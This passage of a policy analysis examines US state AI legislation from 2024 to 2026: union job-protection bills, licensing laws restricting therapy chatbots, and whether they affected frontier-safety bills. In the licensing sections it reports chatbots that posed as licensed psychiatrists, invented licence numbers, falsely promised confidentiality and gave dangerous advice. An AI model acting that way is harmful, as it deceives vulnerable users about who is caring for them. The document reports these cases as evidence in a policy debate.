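The Teamsters asked for much more with two bills, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024, which would have required a trained human operator in every self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. That would have removed most of the savings from driverless trucks, since companies would still have had to pay someone to sit in the cab. The Teamsters said the bills would protect other road users as well as drivers' jobs. Newsom vetoed both, saying the state's motor vehicle department already had the authority to regulate the trucks.

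### New York and New Jersey

New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in its 2026 session. The act would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to tell the state each year how many workers AI had displaced, how many hours it had cut or added, and how many jobs they had left unfilled because of it. The state would publish the totals by industry and region. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) reports that on 27 August the sponsors, supported by the AFL-CIO (the largest US federation of unions), the Communications Workers and the Teamsters, were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it.

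The act wouldn't save any jobs by itself, but unions could use the figures to argue for stronger laws. The figures may be unreliable, because a company that introduces a chatbot in the same year that its sales fall has to decide for itself how many of its layoffs to attribute to AI.

The New Jersey AFL-CIO began a campaign on 24 September 2026 for the FAIR Act (Fair AI Regulations at Work), which was still before the legislature at the time. *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign* (Pizarro, 2026) describes politicians who wanted to appear to protect jobs without angering the building trades by criticising data centres.

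### Replacement bans are rare

Only a few of these measures prevent an employer from replacing a worker with AI, although journalists and politicians often describe them all as protecting jobs.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 928, AB 2148 (California) | Ban replacement of state university faculty and public school staff | Signed September 2026 |
| AB 316, AB 2286 (California) | Would have banned heavy trucks with no human operator | Vetoed 2023 and 2024 |
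| AB 1609 (California) | Requires human customer service on request | Signed September 2026 |
| AB 2602 (California) | Requires informed consent to some digital replicas | Signed September 2024 |
| SB 947 (California) | Requires human review of some firings and discipline | Signed September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
| AB 1331, AB 1883 (California) | Limit surveillance | Signed September 2026 |
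| SB 951 (California) | Requires more information about AI layoffs | Signed September 2026 |
| AI Labor Information Act (New York) | Would require yearly reports on AI and jobs | Passed; awaiting signature on 27 August 2026 |
| FAIR Act (New Jersey) | Would set rules for AI at work | Before the legislature on 24 September 2026 |

Both replacement bans that passed cover public education, where the state pays the salaries and no private company loses a chance to cut costs. The truck bills would have taken that chance away from an entire industry, and they failed. The laws that passed for private employers mostly require them to inform workers, review decisions and stop some kinds of monitoring, none of which limits how fast they can automate.

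### The unions' split over data centres

Unions disagree much more about whether to slow the growth of AI itself. The argument is mainly about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Some politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, want a national moratorium on building data centres.

Construction unions oppose moratoriums on data centres because these projects provide much work while other building has declined. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that private non-residential construction spending, excluding data centres, fell by nearly 8 per cent in the year to June 2026. Spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, a local branch of the electricians' union has taken on hundreds of new apprentices because of data centres. A steady supply of projects may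 matter more than any workplace law to workers who move between temporary projects.

Technology companies have encouraged this support by hiring union labour. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. The next month, it announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. Its member unions have since been among the most active opponents of state and national limits on data centres.

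The American Federation of Teachers has partnered with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train schoolteachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, appeared at the event where Sanders introduced his moratorium bill, but later said the union didn't support a national moratorium. Teachers who expect to use AI in class have reason to want training and some say over how schools use it, which a moratorium wouldn't give them.

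Don Slaiman of the Virginia electricians wrote that people who enjoy streaming films, online banking and chatbots should support the data centres that run them. The Office and Professional Employees International Union disagrees. Its president, Tyler Turner, replied in September that all of labour should oppose building data centres because of the technology they make possible. Office workers get few of the construction jobs and are among the people AI is most likely to replace.

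National union leaders have been reluctant to take sides between their members, even though about seven in ten Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area. Mills Rodrigo thinks the leaders are wasting a chance to turn local protests into a wider campaign against AI. That is probably true if their aim is to slow AI down, but a federation that campaigned to stop data centre construction would be asking some of its most powerful members to give up their best source of work.

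Workplace bills let the federations avoid this conflict. California's building trades supported SB 947 because requiring a human check on firings doesn't stop construction projects. The Iron Workers, another construction union, supported SB 1047 and SB 53, possibly for the same reason, since neither bill limited construction. These unions would find it much harder to support a safety bill that capped the computing power available for AI.

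## Laws that reserve work for licensed professionals

Unions usually have to persuade legislators to pass new laws to protect their members from AI. Therapists, nurses and lawyers have an advantage because state law already reserves much of their work for licence holders.

### How licensing law reaches AI

Practice laws let only licensed people do certain work, such as diagnosing an illness, while title laws restrict only the use of names such as "nurse" or "psychologist". Licensees must also use their own judgement, so a doctor who accepts a diagnosis from software without checking it risks losing their licence.

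Only people can get these licences. Applicants typically need a degree and supervised practice, and must pass an exam. Once they are licensed, a state board can discipline them. However well software works, it can do the reserved work only as a licensee's tool, unless the law changes.

Regulators can use these laws against AI companies without waiting for new ones. In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose platform lets users create chatbot characters and talk to them. According to Dechert, a law firm, the state alleges that a character called "Emilie" claimed to have practised psychiatry for seven years and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie more than 45,000 times by mid-April. The company says that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer.

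### Therapy bans in Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, or HB 1806, became law in August 2025. It bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make its own decisions about treatment or detect emotions. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation.

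The act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Its definition of a licensed professional also leaves out physicians, so the limits on therapists' use of AI don't seem to apply to psychiatrists.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) is a narrower ban. It prohibits companies from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to provide what would be professional mental health care if a person provided it, and from claiming that a system can provide such care. The maximum fine is $15,000 per violation. The ban does not cover a general chatbot that a user treats as a therapist, as long as nobody built or marketed it for therapy.

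Social workers pushed for both laws. NASW-IL (2025), the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, called HB 1806 its own initiative. The Nevada chapter helped draft AB 406 and afterwards celebrated "A Profession-Led Victory" in NASW-NV's *AI regulation in Nevada*. The Illinois Senate passed HB 1806 by 56 to 0, and Nevada's Assembly passed AB 406 by 42 to 0, according to the bill tracker Plural Policy (2025). Stigler's theory predicts that such bills will pass easily, as these did. Employers, however, opposed California's SB 947 to the end.

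The Nevada chapter was open about its members' interests. In May 2025, its lobbyist, Tessyn Opferman, warned the Senate Committee on Education that insurance companies saw AI as a cheaper option than human therapists. Its executive director, Kyle Hillman, told the committee that "we are also protecting licensed professionals" (Nevada Legislature, *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Education*, 2025).

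They also argued for AB 406 on safety grounds, citing the suicides of a 14-year-old who had confided in a Character.AI chatbot and of a Belgian man who had talked at length with a chatbot called Eliza. But Hillman assured the committee that people could still use chatbots as friends and companions. The bill would therefore have done little about the chatbots in those two cases unless they had also posed as therapists.

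Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* criticizes the hearings as one-sided and says the big technology trade associations stayed away. Nobody spoke against the bill at the May hearing, but the minutes show that the trade association TechNet had already asked for changes to two definitions and that the social workers had accepted both. TechNet evidently knew about the ban and chose not to fight it, perhaps because few of its members sell therapy.

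Hillman told the Nevada senators that other chapters of his association were also talking to legislators in their states. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) reports that Idaho and Tennessee also had laws on therapy chatbots by April 2026. Maine has since followed Illinois in reserving therapy for licensed professionals.

### Protected titles in Oregon and California

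The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025) protects only nurses' titles. It bars a "nonhuman entity" from using any of eight titles, including registered nurse and nurse practitioner. Its chief sponsor, Representative Travis Nelson, is a registered nurse. His original version covered the word "nurse" itself and passed the House 53 to 4, but the Senate replaced the word with the list of titles, which does not include "nurse" alone. The governor signed the amended bill in June 2025.

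California's AB 489, by Assemblymember Mia Bonta, took effect in January 2026. It bars companies from using terms in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed person is providing care or advice. For example, a company can't put "Dr" in its chatbot's name if users would take that to mean a human doctor. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill with SEIU California, a union with many healthcare workers.

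A company can obey both laws by changing a product's name and presentation. The software can still do the same work, so the laws protect patients from deception but don't give nurses or doctors much protection from competition.

### Nurses and doctors disagree over AB 1979

Bonta's next bill, AB 1979, came from the California Nurses Association and went much further. An early version would have banned hospitals and clinics from using AI for any activity that requires a licensed professional's judgement. By April 2026, Bonta had narrowed this to a ban on using AI to "replace" professional judgement.

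The California Medical Association still opposed the bill, along with hospitals, health plans, the state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) quotes the doctors' objection that the bill would effectively prohibit AI in core clinical work even under a physician's direct supervision. In response, the committee replaced the ban with a requirement that hospitals make sure staff base no clinical decision solely on an AI system's output.

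Later amendments removed that requirement too. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) requires a hospital or clinic to "take reasonable steps" so that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". The California Federation of Labor Unions describes the law as keeping licensed professionals as the decision-makers, but this clause does not guarantee that, because a nurse who accepts every recommendation on a busy shift still has the ability to refuse one.

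In exchange, the nurses gained limits on replacing licensed staff with AI. By July, the bill also barred facilities from using AI to "independently perform any clinical function" that the law reserves for licensees. The final text also bars them from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in such work. A hospital therefore can't replace a nurse with a cheaper, unlicensed assistant who follows an AI's instructions. Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026.

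The doctors' association had sponsored AB 489 a year earlier, so it was willing to protect its members' titles but not to restrict their tools. Health professions don't naturally take the same side on AI, because many doctors run practices in which AI helps them see more patients, whereas a nurse employed by a hospital may view it as a replacement.

AB 1979 also leaves patients free to get advice from chatbots at home, though it requires companies that market health chatbots to follow the state's medical privacy rules.

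### New York's S7263 and professional advice

New York's S7263, by State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, would have covered much more of what ordinary chatbots do. The original bill would have made a chatbot's operator liable for "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime under the state's licensing laws if a person gave it. It covered law, medicine and many other professions. Users could have sued for damages even if the operator had told them they were talking to a machine.

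The Senate's technology committee approved the bill 6 to 0 in February 2026, and the Assembly version attracted 36 co-sponsors from both parties. Gonzalez's stated reason was that people "deserve real care from real people", the business news site PYMNTS reported.

Critics found the standard hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argued that the bill reached far beyond impersonation and left courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. The economics blog Marginal Revolution made a related point in *Claude on NY’s Senate Bill S7263*, which published an answer from Anthropic's AI model. According to the answer, an unlicensed person who merely gives advice generally commits no crime, so courts would either find that the bill covered very little or hold chatbots to a stricter rule than people.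 The argument is sound on its own terms, although the bill would have restricted the product that generated it.

In the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026), the association's AI committee backed the bill but expressed "significant concerns" about covering so many professions at once, including interior design. It advised legislators to start with areas such as mental health. Gonzalez didn't take that advice, since her amended version of May 2026 still listed the parts of state law that govern engineers and architects.

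The amended bill dropped users' right to sue and left enforcement to the attorney general, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Dechert reported that the Senate passed this version on 26 May, but LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) shows only an amendment on that date, followed by a referral to the Rules Committee on 5 June. The bill will have to start again in 2027 if neither house acts before the session ends this year.

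### Utah's disclosure rules and supervised trials

Utah's HB 452, which the governor signed in March 2025, lets therapy chatbots operate under conditions (Lopopolo, 2026, *U.S. states are all over the map on how to regulate AI*). A chatbot has to identify itself as AI before the first use, after the user has been away for a week, and whenever the user asks. The company can't sell users' health details or use their messages to choose advertisements.

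A company that files a detailed safety policy with the state gets a legal defence against a charge of practising therapy without a licence. The policy must describe, among other things, how the company tests that its chatbot poses no greater risk to users than a licensed therapist would. This is a sensible standard, but the company runs the tests itself.

Utah also has an AI office that can relax particular rules for a company while the state monitors the results. In January 2026, it announced a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the software can renew that class without them. This lets the state find out how well the software works before deciding whether to change the law for everyone.

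### Can an AI system qualify by performing well?

A licensing law meant to protect the public should take into account whether an AI system does the job as safely as a licensed person, but only Utah's approach does.

| Law | What it restricts | Status | Can AI qualify by performing well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 1806 | Therapy without a licensed person | In force since August 2025 | No |
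| Nevada AB 406 | AI built or marketed for therapy | In force since July 2025 | No |
| Oregon HB 2748 | Eight nursing titles | Signed June 2025 | Not for the titles, but the work is unrestricted |
| California AB 489 | Implying that a licensed person provides the care | In force since January 2026 | Not for the titles, but the work is unrestricted |
| California AB 1979 | AI doing licensed clinical work independently | Signed September 2026 | No |
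| New York S7263, original version | Advice reserved for licensed professionals | Amended, then sent to Senate Rules in June 2026 | No |
| Utah HB 452 | Undisclosed AI and misuse of users' data | Signed March 2025 | Partly, through the company's own tests |
| Utah's supervised trials | Tasks under trial | Prescription trial announced January 2026 | Yes, for the task on trial |

Nevada's legislators considered a way for AI to qualify but left it out of the final law. The committee's chair, Senator Angela Taylor, supported the bill but worried that something much better might appear in six months, while the legislature wouldn't meet again for two years. Tom Clark of the Nevada Association of School Boards suggested exempting any AI system that a federal agency or national association recommended as safe. Reason reports that the bill's sponsor did not consider this a friendly amendment. The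 law requires the state's education department to examine the accuracy of AI tools, but only those that school staff use.

Opferman replied to Taylor that legislators could adjust the law if the technology improved. They could, but the social workers who wrote the law would then have a reason to defend it, and no organised group of clients would be asking for the change.

Supporters of exclusion have better arguments than that one. A therapist who harms a client can lose their licence and the income that comes with it. A company can change its model after a test, so good results for one version don't guarantee good results for the next. Small trials can also miss rare harms. In 2025, Dartmouth researchers tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. The 106 who used it improved much more than those on a waiting list, and symptoms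 of depression fell by about half on average. But if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 106 users would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such a case.

These are reasons for large trials, monitoring after release and new tests after major updates, as regulators already require for some medical products. They don't justify a permanent ban on a system that has passed such tests. Italy has a similar rule that limits AI to a supporting role in the professions.

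### Cheap help against the risk of harm

Public-choice critics, following Olson and Stigler, object that these bans protect therapists but harm clients, who lose an option that many never knew they had. In a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye calls the Illinois and Nevada laws "professional-licensing moats" that hurt low-income people who would rather have some help than none.

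Chandler Cooks, a supporter of the Nevada bill, told the committee that nearly one in five young people has a mental health disorder and that 60 per cent of these get no treatment. Cooks saw this as an opportunity for unscrupulous companies. But the figures also support the bill's critics, because young people who get no treatment have no therapist whose work the law would protect. The useful comparison for them is between a chatbot and no treatment.

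Supporters of these laws reply that a bad chatbot can be worse than no help. The Illinois licensing regulator cited a news report about a therapy chatbot that recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict (IDFPR, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America led a coalition that complained to all 50 states about chatbots on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that posed as therapists, invented licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. Users can't easily tell good advice from bad, especially in a crisis, and this difficulty is the usual justification for licensing people.

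These cases are good evidence for rules against deception and for minimum safety standards. They are weaker evidence for bans that apply to good and bad products alike, because nobody has counted how many users such chatbots harm and help. A reasonable law could punish the fake psychiatrist in Pennsylvania and still permit a chatbot that had done well in large clinical trials.

### What research on licensing found

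Economists have mostly studied licensing by comparing stricter rules with looser ones. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle, 2000) examined the dental records of 464 new Air Force recruits who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing for dentists did not have healthier teeth. Prices were about 11 per cent higher in the strictest states, and dentists there earned more. The sample was small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

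Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, studied states that allowed nurse practitioners to do more without a doctor's supervision. Using insurance claims, they found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3 to 16 per cent. They found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice premiums. Under the stricter rules, doctors earned more and nurse practitioners, who are also licensed, earned less.

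Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, used data from an online platform where homeowners hire plumbers, painters and other tradespeople. The platform displayed a worker's licence only after verifying it, so the researchers could compare customers' choices before and after the licence appeared. The licence had little effect on those choices, while prices and reviews had a large effect. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of customers mentioned licensing as a reason for choosing someone. States with stricter licensing rules had less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied. Satisfaction is an imperfect measure, since a customer may be happy with an electrician's work and not discover until years later that the wiring was dangerous.

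Licensing saved lives in at least one case. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) compared American states and cities that began to license midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. They found that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 per cent. Before licensing, many midwives had no formal training, and basic hygiene greatly affected whether a mother survived.

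None of these studies compared people with AI. The market for therapy chatbots is probably more like early midwifery than modern dentistry, because companies can enter it without meeting any minimum standard. That is a reason to set one, but midwives who met the new requirements could keep practising, whereas no AI system can qualify to provide therapy under the Illinois and Nevada laws. The research therefore supports a basic test of competence much better than it supports reserving the work for people.

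### Catastrophic risk

None of these laws contains a frontier-safety provision. S7263 would even have exempted companies that only license their models to a chatbot's operator, according to *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* (Yolin, 2026). A developer could comply with the Illinois law by withdrawing a therapy product from the state, which would not make the underlying model any safer.

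The sponsors hardly discussed the subject either, and nobody proposed a clause about it. The initials of the Illinois act spell WOPR, the name of the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. NASW-IL quoted Hillman, who borrowed a line from the film to say that, when it comes to replacing therapists with AI, "the only winning move is not to play that game". At the Nevada hearing, a senator brought up *I, Robot*, and Assemblymember Jovan Jackson, the bill's sponsor, added *The Terminator* and mentioned "a real concern about the future".

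Some people care about both professional licensing and frontier safety. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, also sponsored a separate 2026 bill on chatbots for minors that prohibits unsupervised therapy, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Laye opposes the therapy bans but supports frontier safety measures for the largest developers, including safety protocols, incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

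## Did job-protection campaigns help, weaken or displace state safety bills?

None of the four frontier bills that reached a governor limited the replacement of workers, and none of the union or licensing bills contained a frontier-safety provision. Any effect of either group of bills on the other was therefore mostly indirect. Unions might have helped a safety bill win votes or a governor's signature, or their own bills might have used up the time and goodwill it needed.

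### Did the frontier bills need union votes?

A California bill needs 21 of 40 votes in the Senate and 41 of 80 in the Assembly. The Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0, so union support decided the outcome only if it accounted for at least 17 of those votes, which is very unlikely. However, the senators were voting on an early version about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Senate vote at the top of its analysis of the much longer September text, so readers could mistake it for a vote on that text. The committee's own 10 to 0 vote in July is better evidence that SB 53 had more support than it needed, because Wiener had added the safety duties by then.

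SB 1047 had fewer votes to spare. It got 48 in the Assembly, so losing eight would have killed it. If the state's labour federation had campaigned against it, eight Democrats might well have withheld their votes. But there is no record of a legislator who voted for the bill because unions asked, and the governor vetoed it. An override would have taken 54 Assembly votes, six more than the bill got. Even SB 947, the unions' own top priority, later fell one vote short of that number, so a few letters of support were unlikely to have won SB 1047 the six it needed.

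Illinois's SB 315, which nobody in the House opposed, didn't need union votes either.

### What unions put first

Unions let other groups lead on frontier AI bills. In its agenda for the last weeks of the 2024 session, the California Labor Federation (2024) listed AB 2602, the bill on performers' digital replicas, as one it co-sponsored with SAG-AFTRA. It only supported SB 1047, a frontier bill, and the evidence for that support comes from the bill's sponsors.

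The difference was clearer in 2026, when Newsom was expected to run for president. Union leaders gave him a slate of nine AI bills from the federation, the nurses, the Teamsters, the Communications Workers and SAG-AFTRA, and said his decisions would affect their support for a presidential campaign. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. There is no sign that unions used this pressure to support a frontier bill.

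Unions also grade legislators on their votes, and an incumbent with a low grade can lose an endorsement. Frontier bills are poorly suited to this grading. The teachers' union CFT graded one Assembly member, Al Muratsuchi, on 27 votes in its *2025 Legislative Scorecard California State Assembly* (2025), so one vote more or less would have changed his score by less than four percentage points. And a bill that almost everyone votes for doesn't distinguish a union's allies from its opponents, so even a union that cared about catastrophic risk would have had little reason to score it.

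### What union support added when governors decided

In one month of 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047 despite SAG-AFTRA's letter supporting it, signed the performers' bills, and vetoed the Teamsters' bill on driverless trucks. Union support was evidently not enough to save a bill he disliked, even a union's own bill.

In 2025 Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which the labour federation supported, and about two weeks later vetoed SB 7, which the federation had sponsored. Signing SB 7 would have done more to please the federation. SB 53 also had Anthropic's support and followed much of the advice of experts Newsom had appointed, and these are enough to explain why he signed it, even without the unions' support.

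The best evidence that unions can change a governor's mind is that Newsom signed SB 947 in 2026 after rejecting its predecessor. Unions had tied the bill to his presidential hopes, but McNerney had also removed most of what Newsom and the employers disliked. Nobody can say how much each of these influenced him. The unions kept some leverage after he signed, since an AFL-CIO spokesman told Johnson it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

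In New York, labour groups' endorsement of the RAISE Act may have made it more awkward for Hochul to veto the bill, but she still had it rewritten.

If unions fought for only one clause in a frontier bill, it would probably be whistleblower protection, which is ordinary labour law applied to AI companies. Legislators also seem to find it the easiest part to accept. In 2026, Connecticut enacted whistleblower protection for frontier developers' employees but left out risk assessments, incident reports and audits (Brennen 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Yet in September 2025, SB 53 lost its protection for contractors while three labour organisations were on its list of supporters. They may have objected in private, but if so, they did not prevent the change.

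### What labour got from SB 53, and what industry got

SB 53 does contain some provisions for labour, in its section on CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster for research. A 14-member consortium will design the cluster. The Speaker of the Assembly appoints three members to represent "impacted workforce labor organizations". Public-interest groups also get three seats, universities and laboratories get four, and technical experts get four. The consortium must report by January 2027, and its recommendations must cover how CalCompute can prioritise employing the state's existing public workforce.

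These provisions are unrelated to frontier developers' duties. The consortium exists only if the legislature funds it, and the staffing clause calls for a recommendation, not a hiring rule. There is no sign that Wiener gave up any safety text in exchange. The three seats would be useful to a union that wanted to shape how the state uses AI, but they did not weaken the safety provisions.

The changes made for the bill's opponents were much larger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists 13 of them, and none concerns jobs. Besides removing the audits and cutting the fine, the September amendments took away the Attorney General's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. A state department now sends recommendations to the legislature instead, so any update needs a new bill. The amendments also excused false statements about risk if the developer made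 them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. They excluded dangers from information that anyone could already find elsewhere in much the same form. That exemption is sensible for a textbook fact, but developers and regulators could argue over whether a model's step-by-step help counts as "much the same form."

Industry weakened SB 53 and labour didn't, but a job clause could still have weakened the bill by drawing opposition from the grocers, hospitals and other employers who fought SB 947. OCBC, an Orange County business group, graded Assembly members on their SB 7 votes but not on SB 53 in its *2025 Legislative Scorecard* (2025). A bill that combined SB 7's job protections with SB 53's safety rules would have given this group, and thousands of employers like its members, a reason to fight frontier audits.

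### Did job bills crowd out frontier bills?

Very few AI bills deal with frontier models. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) sorted 210 state bills from 2025 that mattered to industry by subject, with some bills falling under more than one.

| Subject | Share of bills introduced in 2025 | Passed by both chambers, by October 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Employment | 9.6% | 1 |
| Health | 8.8% | 5 |
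| Chatbots | 3.8% | 5 |
| Frontier models | 2.9% | 2 |

There were more than three employment bills for every frontier bill. But two of the six or seven frontier bills got through their legislatures (SB 53 and the RAISE Act), compared with one of the 20 or so employment bills, SB 7, which Newsom then vetoed. Gluck and colleagues put another 5.4 per cent of bills under a general "AI safety" heading that includes safety testing and whistleblower rules. If these count as frontier bills too, about one in ten passed, which is still a better rate than for employment bills. Two successes are far too few for a reliable rate, but nothing in these figures suggests that employment bills displaced frontier bills.

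The two frontier laws made up just over 1 per cent of the 159 AI laws that Brennen counted in 2025, and the share was similar in the first half of 2026. Legislators considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). By 1 July, states had enacted 109 AI laws, slightly fewer than at the same point in 2025. Connecticut's whistleblower provision was the only frontier measure among them, and Illinois's SB 315 followed later that month.

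These totals depend heavily on what counts as an AI law. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, from a firm that tracks state bills, lists 144 for 2025. Winters and Weiland (2025), in *Debunking The Deregulators*, used another database and found 219 by August, many of which only set up task forces or allocated money. Comparing subjects within one count is therefore safer than comparing totals from different counts.

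Winters and Weiland also note that state legislators introduce nearly 250,000 bills in a session, so AI bills make up about 0.4 per cent. Frontier bills therefore hardly compete with job bills for a legislature's overall time, but they could still compete for the attention of the few committees and staff who understand AI. The California Assembly's privacy committee is the obvious place to look for this, since it heard SB 53, SB 947 and the nurses' AB 1979, and it approved all three.

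Chatbots are more likely than jobs to have displaced frontier models as a subject of state legislation, if any subject has. In the first half of 2026, states enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, out of more than 100 bills. This may be partly because the Trump administration, which was trying to discourage state AI laws, had said it would leave child safety laws alone. That would have made chatbots a less risky subject for legislators regardless of what unions did.

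Crowding out could also happen before anyone writes a bill, and counting bills would not detect it. But a simpler explanation for why most states have never considered a frontier bill is that legislators who rely on advice from state committees set up to study AI may not think of catastrophic risk at all. In *Regulating AI: Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues analysed reports by 18 of these committees. The reports covered the benefits of AI more than its risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague.

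### Three sessions in California

Newsom's decisions in 2024 and 2025 look at first like a trade-off, with either the workers or the safety groups getting their law each year.

| Session | Job and profession bills | Safety bills |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Performers' AB 2602 and AB 1836 signed; driverless-truck AB 2286 vetoed | SB 1047 vetoed |
| 2025 | Professional-titles AB 489 signed; SB 7 vetoed | SB 53 signed |
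| 2026 | Seven of nine union priorities signed, two vetoed | SB 813 signed |

The pattern depends partly on which bills are compared. Newsom vetoed both the job bill and the safety bill in 2024 if the truck bill is used as that year's job bill, and he signed both in 2025 if AB 489 is used. Even with the best-known bills, two years prove very little, because deciding each bill by coin toss would give the job bill and the safety bill opposite outcomes in both years a quarter of the time.

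Newsom's stated reasons don't suggest a trade either. He objected to SB 1047's thresholds and complained that SB 7 "fails to directly address incidents of misuse", as HR Dive reported. He also wasn't limited to one AI law a year. In 2025 he signed eight AI bills and vetoed three, according to *California’s Newsom Signs 8 AI Bills and Vetoes 3 Others*. Too much else changed between sessions to attribute the different outcomes to a trade. SB 53 was a much weaker bill than SB 1047, an expert group had reported in between, and by 2026 Newsom was preparing for a presidential race. The 2026 regular session was also his last as governor, so there won't be a fourth session to test the idea.

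Nobody has produced direct evidence of a trade, such as an aide's account of one.

The 2026 session is the hardest to reconcile with crowding out, because McNerney, who wrote SB 947, also wrote a safety bill. His SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess the risks of AI, and Newsom signed it three weeks before SB 947, according to the California Senate's *2026 Legislative and Budget Packages* (2026). If a union campaign had used up an author's time and political capital, McNerney's other AI bill should have done worse. The review under SB 813 is voluntary, according to the California Senate's *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours* (2026), and that may have helped the bill. A companion bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan creates a register of AI auditors. Neither bill restores the compulsory audits that were removed from SB 53, so California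 still requires less auditing than Illinois.

On the day he signed SB 947, Newsom also signed AB 1864, which requires companies that make synthetic genes to verify their customers and screen what they ship. These checks could help stop someone from building a biological weapon, with or without AI's help. AB 1864 therefore addresses one of the catastrophes that frontier bills are about, although it isn't a frontier-safety provision.

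Job laws might also displace safety laws in a subtler way. In his announcement that day, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), Newsom presented all these bills as part of the state's "AI safety framework", which now includes a ban on surveillance in workplace bathrooms. The ban is a good law, but a governor who can call it AI safety may feel less pressure to sign a frontier law that is politically harder for him. This is speculation, and Newsom had already signed SB 53.

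### Child-safety groups as allies

Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and Tech Oversight California supported SB 53 while absorbed in a fight over companion chatbots. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how two competing bills reached Newsom that September.

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. State Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 required much less. Companies had to tell users they were talking to a machine, have a procedure for suicidal users, and take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from steering minors towards sexual conduct. Several technology trade groups had opposed both bills. After winning concessions on SB 243, some backed it as the alternative to AB 1064.

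The industry groups had more money. In the first half of 2025, four of them reported spending almost $500,000 on lobbying in California, compared with about $96,000 for Common Sense and Tech Oversight California. These sums also cover lobbying on many other bills. The American Innovators Network, the start-up lobby that also fought the RAISE Act, ran more than two dozen advertisements saying that AB 1064 would hurt classrooms.

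Amendments to SB 243 removed provisions including its independent audits. Common Sense, the Tech Oversight Project and California's paediatricians withdrew their support days before the final vote, and Mothers Against Media Addiction also dropped its support. The paediatricians warned that the bill could mislead parents into thinking their children were protected. SB 243 passed without these groups' support, and Newsom signed it but vetoed AB 1064.

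This is the best-documented case of one AI bill displacing another, and both bills were about child safety. The industry could support the weaker bill, and the governor could sign it, instead of the stronger one. The bills' authors voted for each other's bills and wanted both to become law, so they weren't trading one for the other. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had been consulted on the late amendments to SB 243. For frontier-safety groups, a weak frontier bill is therefore a bigger threat than a strong job-protection bill.

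SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the same month, and the child-safety groups stayed on its list of supporters. The committee's staff warned that they may not have had time to react. Still, the contrast suggests that they would fight over audits in their own bill but accept someone else's bill without them. Unions behaved similarly.

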